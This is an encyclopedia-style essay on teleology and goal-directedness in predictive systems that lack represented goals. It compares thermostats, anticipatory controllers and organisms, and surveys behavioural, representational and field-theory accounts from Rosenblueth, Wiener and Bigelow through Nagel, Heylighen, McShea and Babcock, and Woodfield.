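# Teleology and goal-directedness in predictive systems without represented goals

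## Anticipation, reaction and the problem of a goal that lies in the future

Teleology is the explanation of something by the end it serves. For example, a woman runs every morning for the sake of her health, and animals have kidneys in order to clear waste from the blood. Biologists and doctors rely heavily on such explanations, and philosophers have argued over them since Plato and Aristotle. The hardest cases are systems that prepare for an event before it happens, although nothing inside them seems to represent a goal. Trees in cold countries, for instance, stop growing once the autumn days have shortened to a certain length, before winter sets in. Whether a tree literally does this in order to survive the winter, or whether a bacterium or a machine that does something similar acts for a goal, depends on what it means to act for the sake of something.

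### Explaining by what has not happened

Causes come before their effects, but an end comes after the thing it is supposed to explain. A kidney has to be in the body before it can filter anything, so its filtering seems to explain its presence only if the future can act on the present, as Garson points out in *Function and Teleology*. Philosophers call this the problem of backward causation. Spinoza made this objection in the seventeenth century, writing that the doctrine of final causes "turns Nature completely upside down" (quoted in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*).

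The problem is harder when the goal is never reached. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, raises the case of a salmon that is swimming back to the stream where it hatched, although the stream has dried up. Even if later events could cause earlier ones, the salmon's arrival could not cause its journey, because it never arrives.

For people, this problem has a familiar solution. The runner runs because of her idea of being healthy and her belief that running will get her there, not because of her future health. The idea exists before the run, so the cause precedes its effect, and the explanation still mentions the future because the idea is about a future state. The explanation also works if she fails, since a person can want and work towards something that never happens.

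But this requires a mind, or at least something that serves the same function as the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists standing objections to teleology that the biologist Ernst Mayr compiled in 1988, including backward causation and mentalism, which means attributing a mind where there is none. An explanation of the tree can run into either objection. Saying that the coming winter stops the growth puts the cause after the effect, and saying that an idea of winter stops it attributes a mind to the tree.

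Philosophers have given different accounts of purpose in things that have no idea of a goal. Thomas Aquinas held that a mind outside them directs them. Mindless things act for an end, he wrote, "as the arrow is shot to its mark by the archer", and the archer is God. On one of the views that Garson finds in Kant, purposes in nature guide research but have no place in causal explanation. Many philosophers of biology now look to the past. Kidneys filtered blood in earlier animals, which survived and bred, and so animals have kidneys today. The filtering that explains today's kidneys has already happened in other individuals of the same kind, so the cause comes before its effect.

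That last reply seems to answer the timing problem completely, but it explains why a kind of thing exists. It is less clear what it explains about a particular system when that system acts ahead of an event.

### A greenhouse at sunset

A greenhouse is at 17 °C at sunset and then cools by 3 °C an hour. The air must not fall below 15 °C. The heater is strong enough to stop the cooling, but it gives no heat until an hour after it comes on. Without heating, the air would take 40 minutes after sunset to cool to 15 °C, so the heater must come on at least 20 minutes before sunset.

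Suppose the grower fits a thermostat and sets it to 15 °C. Forty minutes after sunset, the air cools to 15 °C and the thermostat switches the heater on. The heat takes an hour to arrive, and by then the air has fallen to 12 °C. The plants are cold even though the thermostat worked correctly.

Now the grower replaces the thermostat with a light sensor that turns on the heater when daylight dims to the level found 20 minutes before sunset. The heat arrives 40 minutes after sunset, just as the air cools to 15 °C, and the air stays at that temperature. This circuit is simpler than the thermostat and works better. It does not measure temperature, store the value 15 °C, or calculate anything about the coming night. The only value it stores is a brightness level, which the heater does nothing to produce.

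A more expensive controller has a thermometer, a clock and a small computer. It continually forecasts the temperature an hour ahead, compares the forecast with a stored value of 15 °C, and switches the heater on when the forecast falls to that value. On this evening that happens 20 minutes before sunset, so someone watching only the heater could not tell whether the computer or the light sensor was controlling it.

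The light sensor and the forecasting controller behave differently on other evenings. If the air is at 16 °C at sunset, the light sensor still fires at the same dimness, and the heat arrives when the air is down to 14 °C. If the air starts at 20 °C, the heat arrives at 18 °C, an hour before the plants need it. The forecasting controller switches on 40 minutes before sunset on the cold evening and 40 minutes after sunset on the warm one, and if its forecasts are right, it holds 15 °C both times. The thermostat lets the air fall to 12 °C on all three evenings. A dark thunderstorm in mid-afternoon would set off the light sensor but not the other two.

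Organisms that rely on cues have the same weakness as the light sensor. Bernhardt, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) point out in *Life in fluctuating environments* that a cue is useful only as long as it correlates with the later event, and that when the correlation breaks down, the organism may start preparations that no longer help it.

What the greenhouse brings out is that anticipating or reacting is one distinction, and having or lacking a represented goal is another. People run the two together easily, perhaps because the most familiar anticipators are other people, who do have goals in mind. But the light-wired heater anticipates without a represented goal, and the thermostat, which has the better claim to a represented goal, only reacts. All four combinations occur:

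| | Acts after the disturbance has had an effect | Acts before the disturbance has had an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Has a represented goal | A grower who wants 15 °C and lights a stove once she feels the cold; the thermostat, if its setting counts | The forecasting controller |
| Has no represented goal | The knee reflex | The light-wired heater; a tree that stops growing as the days shorten |

The light-wired heater does serve a goal, the grower's, just as the arrow serves the archer's in Aquinas's example. She chose that level of dimness because she wanted 15 °C, but the idea of 15 °C is in her head, not in the circuit. Nobody wired the tree, so its behavior can't be explained by a designer's goal in the same way. Bernhardt and colleagues class the tree's autumn halt with the daily movements of copepods, tiny crustaceans that sink into deeper water at sunrise, before the surface is bright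 enough for predators that hunt by sight. The tree responds to day length and the copepod to first light, as the heater responds to dimness.

### Is the thermostat's setting a represented goal?

The table's entry for the thermostat is hedged because the device may represent its goal. Okasha describes one way for a system to produce goal-directed behaviour, in which an inner state represents the goal and the system compares that state with its actual state, then changes the actual state to match. He adds that the representation need not be conscious. A thermostat seems to fit this description. When it is set to 18 °C, it brings the air towards 18 °C, and if the fuel runs out, the setting still marks the goal it fails to reach. Garson reports that the philosophers Manier and Adams used this point to deal with failure. They argued that a feedback system is goal-directed because an internal representation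 of the goal governs it, whether or not the system reaches that goal.

The "setting" in an old thermostat is a gap between a metal strip and an electrical contact. The strip bends as it cools and closes the circuit. An engineer can describe the whole process without supposing that the gap represents anything, and the number on the dial is for the person reading it.

Using representation to explain purpose may also be circular. A representation can be wrong, and Garson notes that philosophers often explain this in terms of function, so that a false sign is one that fails to do what it is for. If that explanation is right, nobody can say whether the gap represents 15 °C without first saying what the gap is for, which already assumes the purpose that representation was supposed to explain. Nothing about the greenhouse settles whether the gap represents 15 °C, because the answer depends on how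 much a state must do to count as standing for something, and the accounts of purpose disagree about that.

### The basic terms

A prediction is a state or output of a system that carries information about something later. Anticipation is behaviour that suits a later event and occurs before it. Deans (2021), in *Biological Prescience*, uses the two words interchangeably, but a system can predict without anticipating. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm but does not prepare for it. Deans's test for anticipation in organisms is still a good one because it is based on timing. In a reactive process, preparations such as making an enzyme begin once something has already gone wrong, whereas in an anticipatory process at least some of them begin earlier. The heater's hour of warming up is a preparation in this sense. So, presumably, is the rise in human blood pressure that *Integrating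 reflex, feedback, and prediction* describes, which begins before a person wakes and so cannot be a response to standing up.

Feedback corrects a system according to the measured gap between its present state and a target state. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who brought the idea from engineering into the debate about purpose in 1943, spoke of control "by the margin of error". Feedforward responds to a sign of a coming disturbance before the disturbance has had an effect. Bernhardt and colleagues distinguish the two by what the sensor measures, which is the system's own state in feedback and something in the surroundings in feedforward. The thermostat clearly uses feedback, and the light-wired heater clearly uses feedforward. The forecasting controller has features of both, since it has a target, like the thermostat, but acts on a gap that it has forecast but not yet measured.

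A representation is an internal state that stands for something, rightly or wrongly. A represented goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and guides behaviour towards it *because* it stands for that outcome. The light sensor's threshold guides the greenhouse to 15 °C on an ordinary evening, but it is not a represented goal, because it does not do this by standing for 15 °C.

A goal is the outcome that a behaviour or process is directed towards, while a function is what a part or trait is for. In Okasha's example, a stag's antlers have a function but no goal. Even a single behaviour can have a goal that differs from its function. The philosopher Larry Wright gives the example of plankton whose behaviour has the goal of keeping the light around them steady, but whose function is a different benefit that this brings them.

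"Teleology" can mean the end-directed behaviour that needs explaining as well as the form of explanation, and Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, find both uses in the current literature. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed a separate word, "teleonomy", for the end-directedness of organisms, to distinguish it from conscious purpose and from final causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had the work of Rosenblueth and colleagues in mind. His point was that a biologist can recognise and describe an end without claiming that the end causes anything.

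Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, traces the adjective "teleonomic" to the psychologist Floyd Allport, who used it before Pittendrigh did. In 1937, Allport wanted to describe what a person is habitually trying to do without inventing an inner trait that makes the person do it. Pittendrigh also unfairly blamed Aristotle for confusing ends with productive causes. Hennig observes that Aristotle kept the two apart, as do Dresow and Love. Later writers extended the word's meaning in several ways. Mayr, for example, tied it to processes that run on a program.

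A biologist can use the term "teleonomy" to say that the tree's autumn halt is directed at surviving the winter, without yet explaining why. The term is of little help in deciding which systems it applies to. Pittendrigh thought that an observer could discern some ends by direct observation, but on an evening that starts at 17 °C, an observer would see the same end in the light-wired heater as in the forecasting controller.

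### Five positions and three disputes

Philosophers and scientists have taken five main positions on goal-directedness in predictive systems without represented goals. The first treats goal-directedness as a pattern in behaviour, so a system has a goal if it reliably reaches the same outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances, whatever it has inside. The second holds that a system has a goal only if it represents that goal. The third, a historical and organisational position, explains a trait's function either by the effects for which past selection kept it or by how it helps maintain the system it belongs to. The fourth is active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats goals as a kind of prediction that the system makes true by acting. The fifth treats purpose as a way of describing a system, judged by how useful the description is to the person using it.

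Three questions divide them, or at least create difficulties for them. The first is whether anticipation requires an internal model, a part of the system whose states and changes mirror those of something else and which the system uses. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen included such a model in his definition of an anticipatory system, but the light-wired heater appears to manage without one. The second is whether experiments on single cells can distinguish a response that evolved as preparation from one that merely happens to come early. The third is whether a system trained only to predict can end up steering the events it predicts, as a published forecast of a bank run may help cause the run.

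## Goal-directedness as a pattern in behaviour

A birdwatcher can see that a woodpecker is hunting for grubs without knowing anything about its brain. The bird tries one branch after another until it finds food. If people can recognise a goal by watching, perhaps having a goal is just behaving in a certain way, and nobody needs to find a goal stored inside the animal.

William James gave a well-known illustration of goal-directedness in 1890. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, as Romeo moves towards Juliet. The filings stay pressed against a card placed in their way, but Romeo climbs over a wall or finds another way round. He keeps the same destination and changes his path as often as he needs to, while the filings follow a fixed path whether or not it gets them to the magnet.

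This is an attractive way to think about the tree that stops growing before winter, because it avoids both backward causation and mentalism. It also makes claims about goals easy to check, since an observer can move the food or block the path and see what happens. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, notes that on accounts of this kind a machine that came together by accident could still be goal-directed, because goal-directedness depends only on how a system is organised and behaves now.

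### The classification of 1943

The best-known early version came out of work on anti-aircraft guns. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the difference between the present state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow then wrote a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

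In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define behaviour as any externally detectable change in a thing relative to its surroundings. They deliberately ignore the thing's internal structure and sort behaviour by a series of two-way divisions.

They first classify behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from whatever is acting on it at the time. A thrown object behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird, which steers while the air carries it.

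Active behaviour can be purposeful or random. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A roulette wheel is built to have no purpose, and a clock serves its owner's purpose but does not work towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can also fire at random. By contrast, a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself. To show that purpose is real, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" appeals to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses the drink but not each muscle contraction. This argument is strange in a paper about behaviour seen from outside, because it relies on what the drinker is aware of.

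Rosenblueth and colleagues divide purposeful behaviour by whether feedback controls it. The torpedo uses continuing signals from its target to correct its course. A snake striking at a frog does not correct its strike, because the strike is over before a nerve signal could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. They call only purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback "teleological", so the snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological. They also write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", which is hard to reconcile with the snake example. Perhaps they mean that the snake needs a signal from the frog before the strike but not during it.

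Feedback can also increase errors. If a machine chasing a moving light turns too far, the light's new position makes the machine turn back even harder, and its swings grow until it misses the light. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, show a very similar pattern. When they lift a glass of water, their hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

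Behaviour under feedback may be predictive or not. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, and the 1943 paper finds no evidence that it works out where a moving source is going. Experimenters returned to this question in 2026. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards a place that the mouse has not yet reached. Whether the cat has to calculate that place is disputed, as it is for a baseball outfielder running to catch a fly ball. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because scent gives it information about distance but not about time.

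The order of a prediction depends on how many paths the system has to foresee. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it foresees only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow or a sling requires prediction of a still higher order. Rosenblueth and his co-authors guess that a rat or a dog cannot manage the third or fourth order and that people may be able to go much further.

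In this scheme, prediction is only a refinement of feedback, which excludes some of the cases that matter most here. The light-wired heater in the greenhouse comes on before the cold arrives, but it does not count as predictive because it has no feedback. The same is true of the tree's response to day length. The thrown stone also fits awkwardly, because the thrower can correct his aim only until he lets go. It is surprising that the scheme has no separate place for prediction without feedback, since Wiener and Bigelow had been working on shells that nobody could steer after firing.

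### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacks nearly every step of the paper. He points out that, by the paper's definition, a perfectly still object is "behaving" whenever the things around it move. He also complains that the paper never defines "correlation", whose ordinary meaning is very weak because it requires only that two things stand in some mutual relation.

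This definition is very broad. Suppose a firework burns its own fuel and lands on the roof of a church. It was active, it has reached a final condition, and it now stands in a definite spatial relation to the church. Under the definition, the only reason to deny that landing there was its goal is that an observer would not interpret it that way, so the observer's judgement alone decides whether the firework had that goal.

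Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), remarking that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything in the earlier paper. They ask the reader to imagine a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down, and ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a driver or a mechanism is steering. *The Engineering of Purpose* uses the passage about the car as an epigraph. They also deny that a designer's intentions settle the matter. As Tugby reports, they point out that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people, whatever its designer intended.

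The car example is much better than the definition it was meant to defend. When the man dodges, the car turns after him, but the firework would not have followed the church if someone had moved it. This suggests that goal-directedness depends on how a system responds to changes along the way, rather than on its final state.

The example may not answer Taylor. It shows that an observer has the same evidence of purpose in both cases, but only one of the cars contains somebody who wants to kill the man. Taylor wrote again to say that the reply had removed some of his difficulties but not the fundamental ones. He now offered a conception of purpose based on desires and beliefs, and repeated his suspicion that people identify a machine's goal by tacitly relying on human purposes.

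### The cat at the empty mousehole

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler used the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole to raise two problems that have outlasted the argument with Taylor.

If there is no mouse in the hole, the cat is surely still waiting to catch one. But the 1943 definition requires a final condition in which the cat stands in some relation to another object, and here that object does not exist. The cat also cannot be receiving signals from its goal, since there is no mouse to send them. This problem of the missing goal-object affects much ordinary behaviour, because animals often look for things that are not there.

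Past cases of cats crouching like this and then catching mice help if the cat's goal is already known, but they can't be used to identify the goal. A crouching cat may be waiting for a mouse or a bird. It would also go to a bowl of cream if someone put one down, as Tugby recounts from Scheffler's discussion. The same crouch therefore fits the goals of catching a mouse, catching a bird and drinking cream. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

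The obvious repair is to look at what the cat *would* do. Its goal is to catch a mouse if, were a mouse to appear, the cat would chase and catch it. The mouse no longer has to exist. But Tugby shows that such conditionals fail in the same ways as attempts to define fragility or solubility by what a thing would do if someone struck it or put it in water:

- The owner might offer the cat some salmon at the very moment when the mouse appears. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse and not catch it, although it had been waiting for one until then.
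- A hawk's prey might cast confusing shadows that always make the hawk miss. It would not catch its prey, though that is what it is trying to do.
- The cat would go to the cream if there were any, so the conditional about cream is true, but it was not crouching there for cream.

Defining a cat's goal-directedness as the fact that it would catch the mouse if nothing got in its way requires saying what counts as an obstacle. The possible obstacles are too many to list, and if an obstacle is just whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition is trivial. Tugby concludes that we should take seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems, one that explains what they would do and is not just the fact that they would do it.

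These examples all assume that the cat has one real goal, but someone who thinks that goals are patterns of behaviour need not accept that in every case. If a torpedo steers by the sound of a ship's engines, its goal could be the ship or the sound. In further trials it ignores a silent ship and chases a decoy that makes the right noise, so its goal is the sound. Testing a system under varied conditions can rule out many goals that a single episode leaves open, but it probably cannot narrow them down to exactly one. No trial can settle whether the torpedo is after the thing that makes the noise or the place where the noise is loudest, as long as the two are always together. This hardly matters for a torpedo, but it is harder to accept that there is no further fact about which goal the cat has.

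### Persistence, plasticity and orthogonality

Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, most fully in 1977, defined the pattern more precisely. Nagel denied that a goal has to be an intention or a stored program, and looked for a pattern that anyone could describe without using the word "goal".

Goal-directedness has two main parts, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise have stopped it. A falcon is plastic if it reaches its prey from any corner of a field, and persistent if it changes course when the prey moves.

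Nagel's favourite biological example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. Bedau explains the mechanism in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. When the animal drinks, the proportion of water rises and the kidneys remove more. When it sweats, the proportion falls and the muscles release water into the blood. The proportion returns to about 90 per cent from above or below, after many different disturbances.

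A system can prepare for something without having the flexibility that Sommerhoff and Nagel looked for. In the greenhouse, the forecasting controller held 15 °C however warm the evening began, so it is plastic with respect to that temperature. The light-wired heater held a different temperature each time, so it is not plastic with respect to any of them. It anticipates the cold, but on their account it is not directed at keeping the air at 15 °C. A tree that stopped growing at the same day length whether winter came early or late would likewise anticipate winter without being plastic.

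The thermostat's dial reads 15, but the air fell to 12 °C on all three evenings, so going by the outcomes alone, its goal was 12 °C. Bedau mentions the general problem that a faulty system can reach the wrong state so reliably that the wrong state counts as its goal. Tugby describes a case from the philosopher Douglas Ehring in which a bird of prey regularly wounds its victims and hardly ever kills them, as one would expect if it were trying to wound them.

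Things that nobody takes to have goals can also be plastic and persistent. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and if someone pushes it, it rolls back. Nagel saw that almost anything that settles into an equilibrium would meet these criteria, and he thought a concept that applied to nearly everything would be useless.

His solution was a third requirement, orthogonality, which says that the variables governing the system must be independent: within certain limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble seems to fail this requirement, because its position in the bowl and the laws of physics determine how strongly gravity pulls it back. But no law of nature determines how fast a kidney must remove water when the blood is 91 per cent water. Sommerhoff had a similar requirement. For example, it is physically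 possible for a chicken to peck always to the left of a grain, or not to peck at all, so we need to explain why this chicken pecks where the grain is.

It is much harder to say *which* variables have to be independent. Bedau tries six versions, and none of them separates the blood from the marble and its relatives:

| Proposed requirement | Case that defeats it |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum hanging from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature meets it |
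| At least two independent forces restore the system | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets it |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The blood fails it, since kidneys and muscles each respond only to the water in the blood |
| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | The blood fails it, since a working regulator matches one to the other |
| They are independent except for a balance that the system itself brings about | The marble meets it, since breaking the bowl ends the balance |
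| The causal link between them is not simple and direct | A pendulum meets it if its magnet runs off a distant waterfall and its length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

Nagel defended the version about a balance that the system brings about. His example was the Watt governor, whose weighted arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so regulate its speed. If the governor is not connected to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The balance between them therefore depends on how the machine is put together, not only on laws of nature. Bedau replies that the same is true of a marble in a bowl, because it stops returning to the bottom if someone smashes the bowl.

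The 1943 classification does better than Nagel's in one respect, because it counts only active behaviour as purposeful. This excludes the marble, which is passive because the energy with which it rolls back comes from the push that moved it up the side. It also excludes the ordinary pendulum, but not one with a steel bob and a battery-powered electromagnet beneath it. That apparatus supplies some of its own energy, yet it still does not seem to be trying to do anything.

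Bedau thinks the marble's movement lacks value, because returning to the bottom of the bowl does no good to anything. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using a marble-like organ inside a bowl-like one. This organ moves exactly as the marble does, but its movement is good for the creature, and the organ is part of a goal-directed system. If he is right, goal-directedness cannot be a pattern in how a thing moves. But the example does not quite show that value makes the difference. The organ would presumably also have a history of natural selection, and it would help to keep the creature alive. Either of these could explain why it seems to have a purpose.

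### Convergence and attractors

Later writers have kept the focus on behaviour and tried to describe the pattern better. In 2012 the philosopher Michael Trestman distinguished explicit goal-directedness, which requires a representation of the goal, from implicit goal-directedness, which does not. A system has an implicit goal when its dynamics bring its behaviour robustly to the same outcome, in the engineering sense that changes in the starting conditions or disturbances along the way have little effect on the outcome. An animal's behaviour usually converges on the result for which selection favoured it, but Trestman treats this as a fact about evolution and not as part of what a goal is, so an animal's goal can differ from the evolutionary function of its behaviour.

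Biologists find it useful to describe goal-directed behaviour separately from its mechanism and evolution. A zoologist can establish that a jumping spider takes detours and still reaches its prey before anyone knows what happens in the spider's nervous system or how the habit evolved. The description often has to come first, because biologists need to know what the behaviour is before they can explain how it works or why it evolved.

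Trestman's distinction also partly solves the problem of the empty mousehole. A cat's crouch at an empty hole can belong to a kind of behaviour that reliably ends in a caught mouse when mice are about, so the goal does not depend on this particular hole. This solution does not work for a goal that nothing could ever reach. Someone may spend his life trying to build a perpetual-motion machine, but neither his behaviour nor anyone else's converges on one. Trestman accepts that a system probably cannot have a physically impossible goal unless it represents that goal. This seems right, and it means that behaviour can account only for implicit goals. The distinction helps less with the problem of multiple goals, since a cat's behaviour converges on mice when there are mice and on cream when there is cream.

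In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen uses the language of dynamical systems to interpret a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor". An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which a system moves from a range of starting points, called the basin of attraction.

Suppose, for example, that a quantity *x* changes at the rate *dx/dt = x − x³*. If *x* starts at 0.2, the rate is positive and *x* rises towards 1. If it starts at 1.5, the rate is negative and *x* falls towards 1. So 1 is an attractor, and its basin is every number above 0. Every value below 0 moves towards a second attractor at −1. If a disturbance knocks *x* from 0.9 down to 0.1, *x* climbs back towards 1, although nothing in the equation compares *x* with 1 and corrects the difference. If the disturbance knocks it down to −0.1, *x* moves towards −1 instead.

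This account explains both plasticity and persistence, along with their limits. A system compensates for disturbances as long as it stays within the same basin, as Heylighen says, but not if they push it out. The account also covers some failures, since a system destroyed when *x* is at 0.7 was still moving towards 1.

The equation would describe a marble rolling through syrup in a dish with two hollows equally well, so an attractor alone does not exclude the marble. The requirement that the system be "far from equilibrium" does exclude it, because a marble can lie at the bottom of a bowl forever without any supply of energy, whereas a living cell keeps its state only as long as matter and energy flow through it. This requirement resembles the 1943 rule that purposeful behaviour must be active, but it also concerns what sustains the end state, not only the movement towards it. Heylighen argues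 that resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, which then maintain themselves, and that these can serve as a model of the first goal-directed systems and of the origin of life.

This answer works well for the marble, but not for every such case. The whirlpool in a draining bath needs a constant flow of water and forms again after someone stirs it, so it appears to meet Heylighen's condition. But Bedau uses the same whirlpool as an example of something with no good of its own.

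Attractors also don't help much with Scheffler's cat. When there is no mouse about, no state of the cat and its surroundings leads to a caught mouse, so catching one is not an attractor. Similarly, the hand of the patient with cerebellar damage swings more widely as the glass gets nearer, so her movements lead away from the state in which the glass is at her lips, though she is certainly trying to drink. Where there is an attractor, it is a state of the whole system. When a steam engine settles down, its speed, the spread of the governor's arms and the flow of steam all settle at once, and there is nothing in the mathematics to show that the speed is the goal.

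### Field theory

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock accept persistence and plasticity as the signs of goal-directedness, but they think most people have looked for its source in the wrong place. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that the direction comes from a larger field that surrounds the system. By "field" they mean any extended physical structure that acts on the things inside it. For example, a sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched is inside the earth's magnetic field. The field is still there wherever a current carries the turtle, so the turtle can use it to get back on course.

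The best evidence in Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* comes from dung beetles. A beetle that has made a ball of dung has to get it away from the pile before other beetles steal it, and the safest way is a straight line. Experimenters found that beetles use the Milky Way to hold a straight line at night. When they fitted beetles with shields that blocked the view of the sky, the beetles lost their way. *Agency as Internal Control* uses this to support a more general argument that guidance from a surrounding field still works after a mistake. A beetle could in principle carry a map in its brain or a fixed list of leg movements, but the map could be out of date, and after a single stumble the list would take the beetle the wrong way.

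Babcock and McShea use the term "field" broadly. It includes the chemical gradients that guide cells in an embryo, and also the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic, which weigh some 96 million pounds in total at the summer peak. The mosquitoes can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou, so the herds move to where there are fewer of them.

They also accept that the marble in the bowl has a goal, to a very small degree, because gravity directs it to the bottom. The degree depends largely on how many levels of fields and things within fields a system contains, and a beetle contains many while the marble contains none. They therefore deny that Bedau's problem is a problem. But their account gives up Nagel's aim of distinguishing goal-directed systems from other things, since it only ranks them by how complicated they are.

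The beetles show that an animal may need something outside itself to stay on course, but not that the field supplies the goal. When a torpedo homes on a ship's sound, the sound gets louder towards the ship, so the field points to the target. The Milky Way does not point away from the dung pile. Two beetles can steer by the same stars as they leave the same pile in opposite directions, and two turtles from different beaches can set off from the same spot in the same magnetic field. Whatever sends them to different places must therefore be in the animals. Babcock and McShea say that the field is the turtle's only source of information about its route. It would be safer to say that the turtle needs the field to follow a route that also depends on something in the turtle.

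### What field surrounds an event that has not happened?

This matters more when a system anticipates. The magnetic field is present while the turtle swims, but the tree stops growing before winter arrives. If a field directs the tree towards surviving the winter, that field must already exist in autumn.

Daylight, the obvious candidate for a field here, can explain what triggers the tree's response but cannot by itself explain why the response suits a winter that has yet to come. Daylight surrounds the tree, and Babcock and McShea already count the light that a sunflower follows as a field, so they could count daylight as one without stretching field theory. But the light directs the sunflower to the sun, and it does not direct the tree to anything in winter. Nor could the light in the greenhouse correct the heater when it came on too early or too late, so the light alone does not explain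 why the heater's response suits the coming night.

For McShea and Babcock, a field must be outside the thing it guides, but it can be inside the organism, because that thing may be a cell or a part of the brain. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) gives circadian rhythms as an example of guidance that comes mostly from inside. This is perhaps their most promising answer for simple anticipation. A daily rhythm continues whether or not the next event has begun, so it could start the rise in blood pressure that comes before a person wakes. The answer would work only for events that happen on a regular schedule, and it would still need an explanation of why the rhythm matches them.

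Their proposal for people and other animals with wants is more ambitious. They concede that wanting seems to involve explicit representations of the future, but suggest that a want is itself a field, probably a large pattern of neural activity, and that the parts of the brain which plan and control movement lie physically inside it. Suppose a man is walking to the post office with a letter. A neighbour stops him for a chat and a dog chases him off the pavement, but the want lasts through both interruptions and turns him back to his route each time. Because the field is already in his brain during the walk, the future visit to the post office doesn't have to act backwards in time to guide him.

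Babcock and McShea use the same idea to distinguish having a goal from acting as an agent. They compare a swimmer whom a rip current carries away from the shore with one who swims out to get away from noisy children. Both move away from the shore in a goal-directed way, but the second swimmer's own fields do most of the directing. It follows that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than in one, because outside the gradient no external field directs it. Babcock and McShea accept this even though the bacterium starves there, since on their view more agency is not always better.

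McShea and Babcock acknowledge that this answer is speculative. They say that nothing known in neurobiology contradicts it but that positive support is lacking. The proposal could still turn out to be false, because they insist that the brain's control centres must literally lie within the larger field. If neuroscientists found that wants arise in small regions that do not surround the parts they guide, that would be evidence against the proposal.

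Even if they found the large fields, these would not fully explain the man's behaviour. A large, long-lasting pattern of activity could explain why he keeps returning to his route, but not why the route leads to the post office rather than the bakery next door. His brain has to differ in some way when he wants to post a letter and when he wants to buy bread, and the field's size and position around the motor centres could be the same in both cases. The natural explanation is that something in the activity stands for the post office, and guides him there because it does. But then the want is a represented goal, and the field theory describes where in the brain the representation is and how large it is.

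## The view that a goal must be represented

A man who walks to the post office also wears down his shoes, passes the bakery and makes a dog bark. He is only trying to reach the post office, and the obvious explanation is that he has it in mind. Many philosophers and psychologists think that every goal must be represented in this way. On their view, a system without a represented goal does not act for the sake of anything.

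This view easily handles the cases that cause behavioural accounts the most trouble. The cat at the empty mousehole is waiting for a mouse because it represents one, and it can represent a mouse even when there is none. If it represents a mouse and not cream, its goal is a mouse.

Okasha also points out that people often try something briefly and then lose interest. A woman might phone her brother once, get no answer and never try again. She was trying to reach him, but her behaviour shows neither persistence nor plasticity. Okasha concludes that the real reason theorists count human actions as goal-directed is that the actions come from a representation of a goal, not that they resemble the regulation of body temperature.

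An animal can also behave as if it had a plan when it has none. *Portia*, a jumping spider, seems to survey the ground before it makes a detour towards its prey, and it keeps going while the prey is out of sight. Okasha describes experiments showing that the spider simply turns one way or the other depending on whether it sees horizontal lines. Explaining the detour by a plan would therefore be wrong, however well the plan fitted the spider's movements.

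### Wants, beliefs and states that resemble them

In *Teleology* (1976), Woodfield defended a detailed version of this view, which he regarded as the traditional one. Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) set out his analysis in their review of the book. In its simple form, a woman runs for the sake of her health if she runs because she wants to be healthy and believes that running will help. In the full form, this desire and belief start and sustain a further desire to go running. Together with a belief that now is the time, that further desire produces an inner state that controls the run.

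The extra steps exclude flukes. The woman's wish to be healthy and her belief about running might upset her so much that she bolts out of the house. Her wish and belief would then have made her run, but she would not be running for her health.

Woodfield also denied that a goal has to be good for the creature. He imagined a calf with a genetic abnormality that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. Sucking the tail does the calf no good, but it is still what the calf is trying to do. He thought that feedback explains how a system reaches a goal, not what it is to have one. In his opinion, a thermostat may have no goal, and people may think it has one only because somebody built it to keep a room warm.

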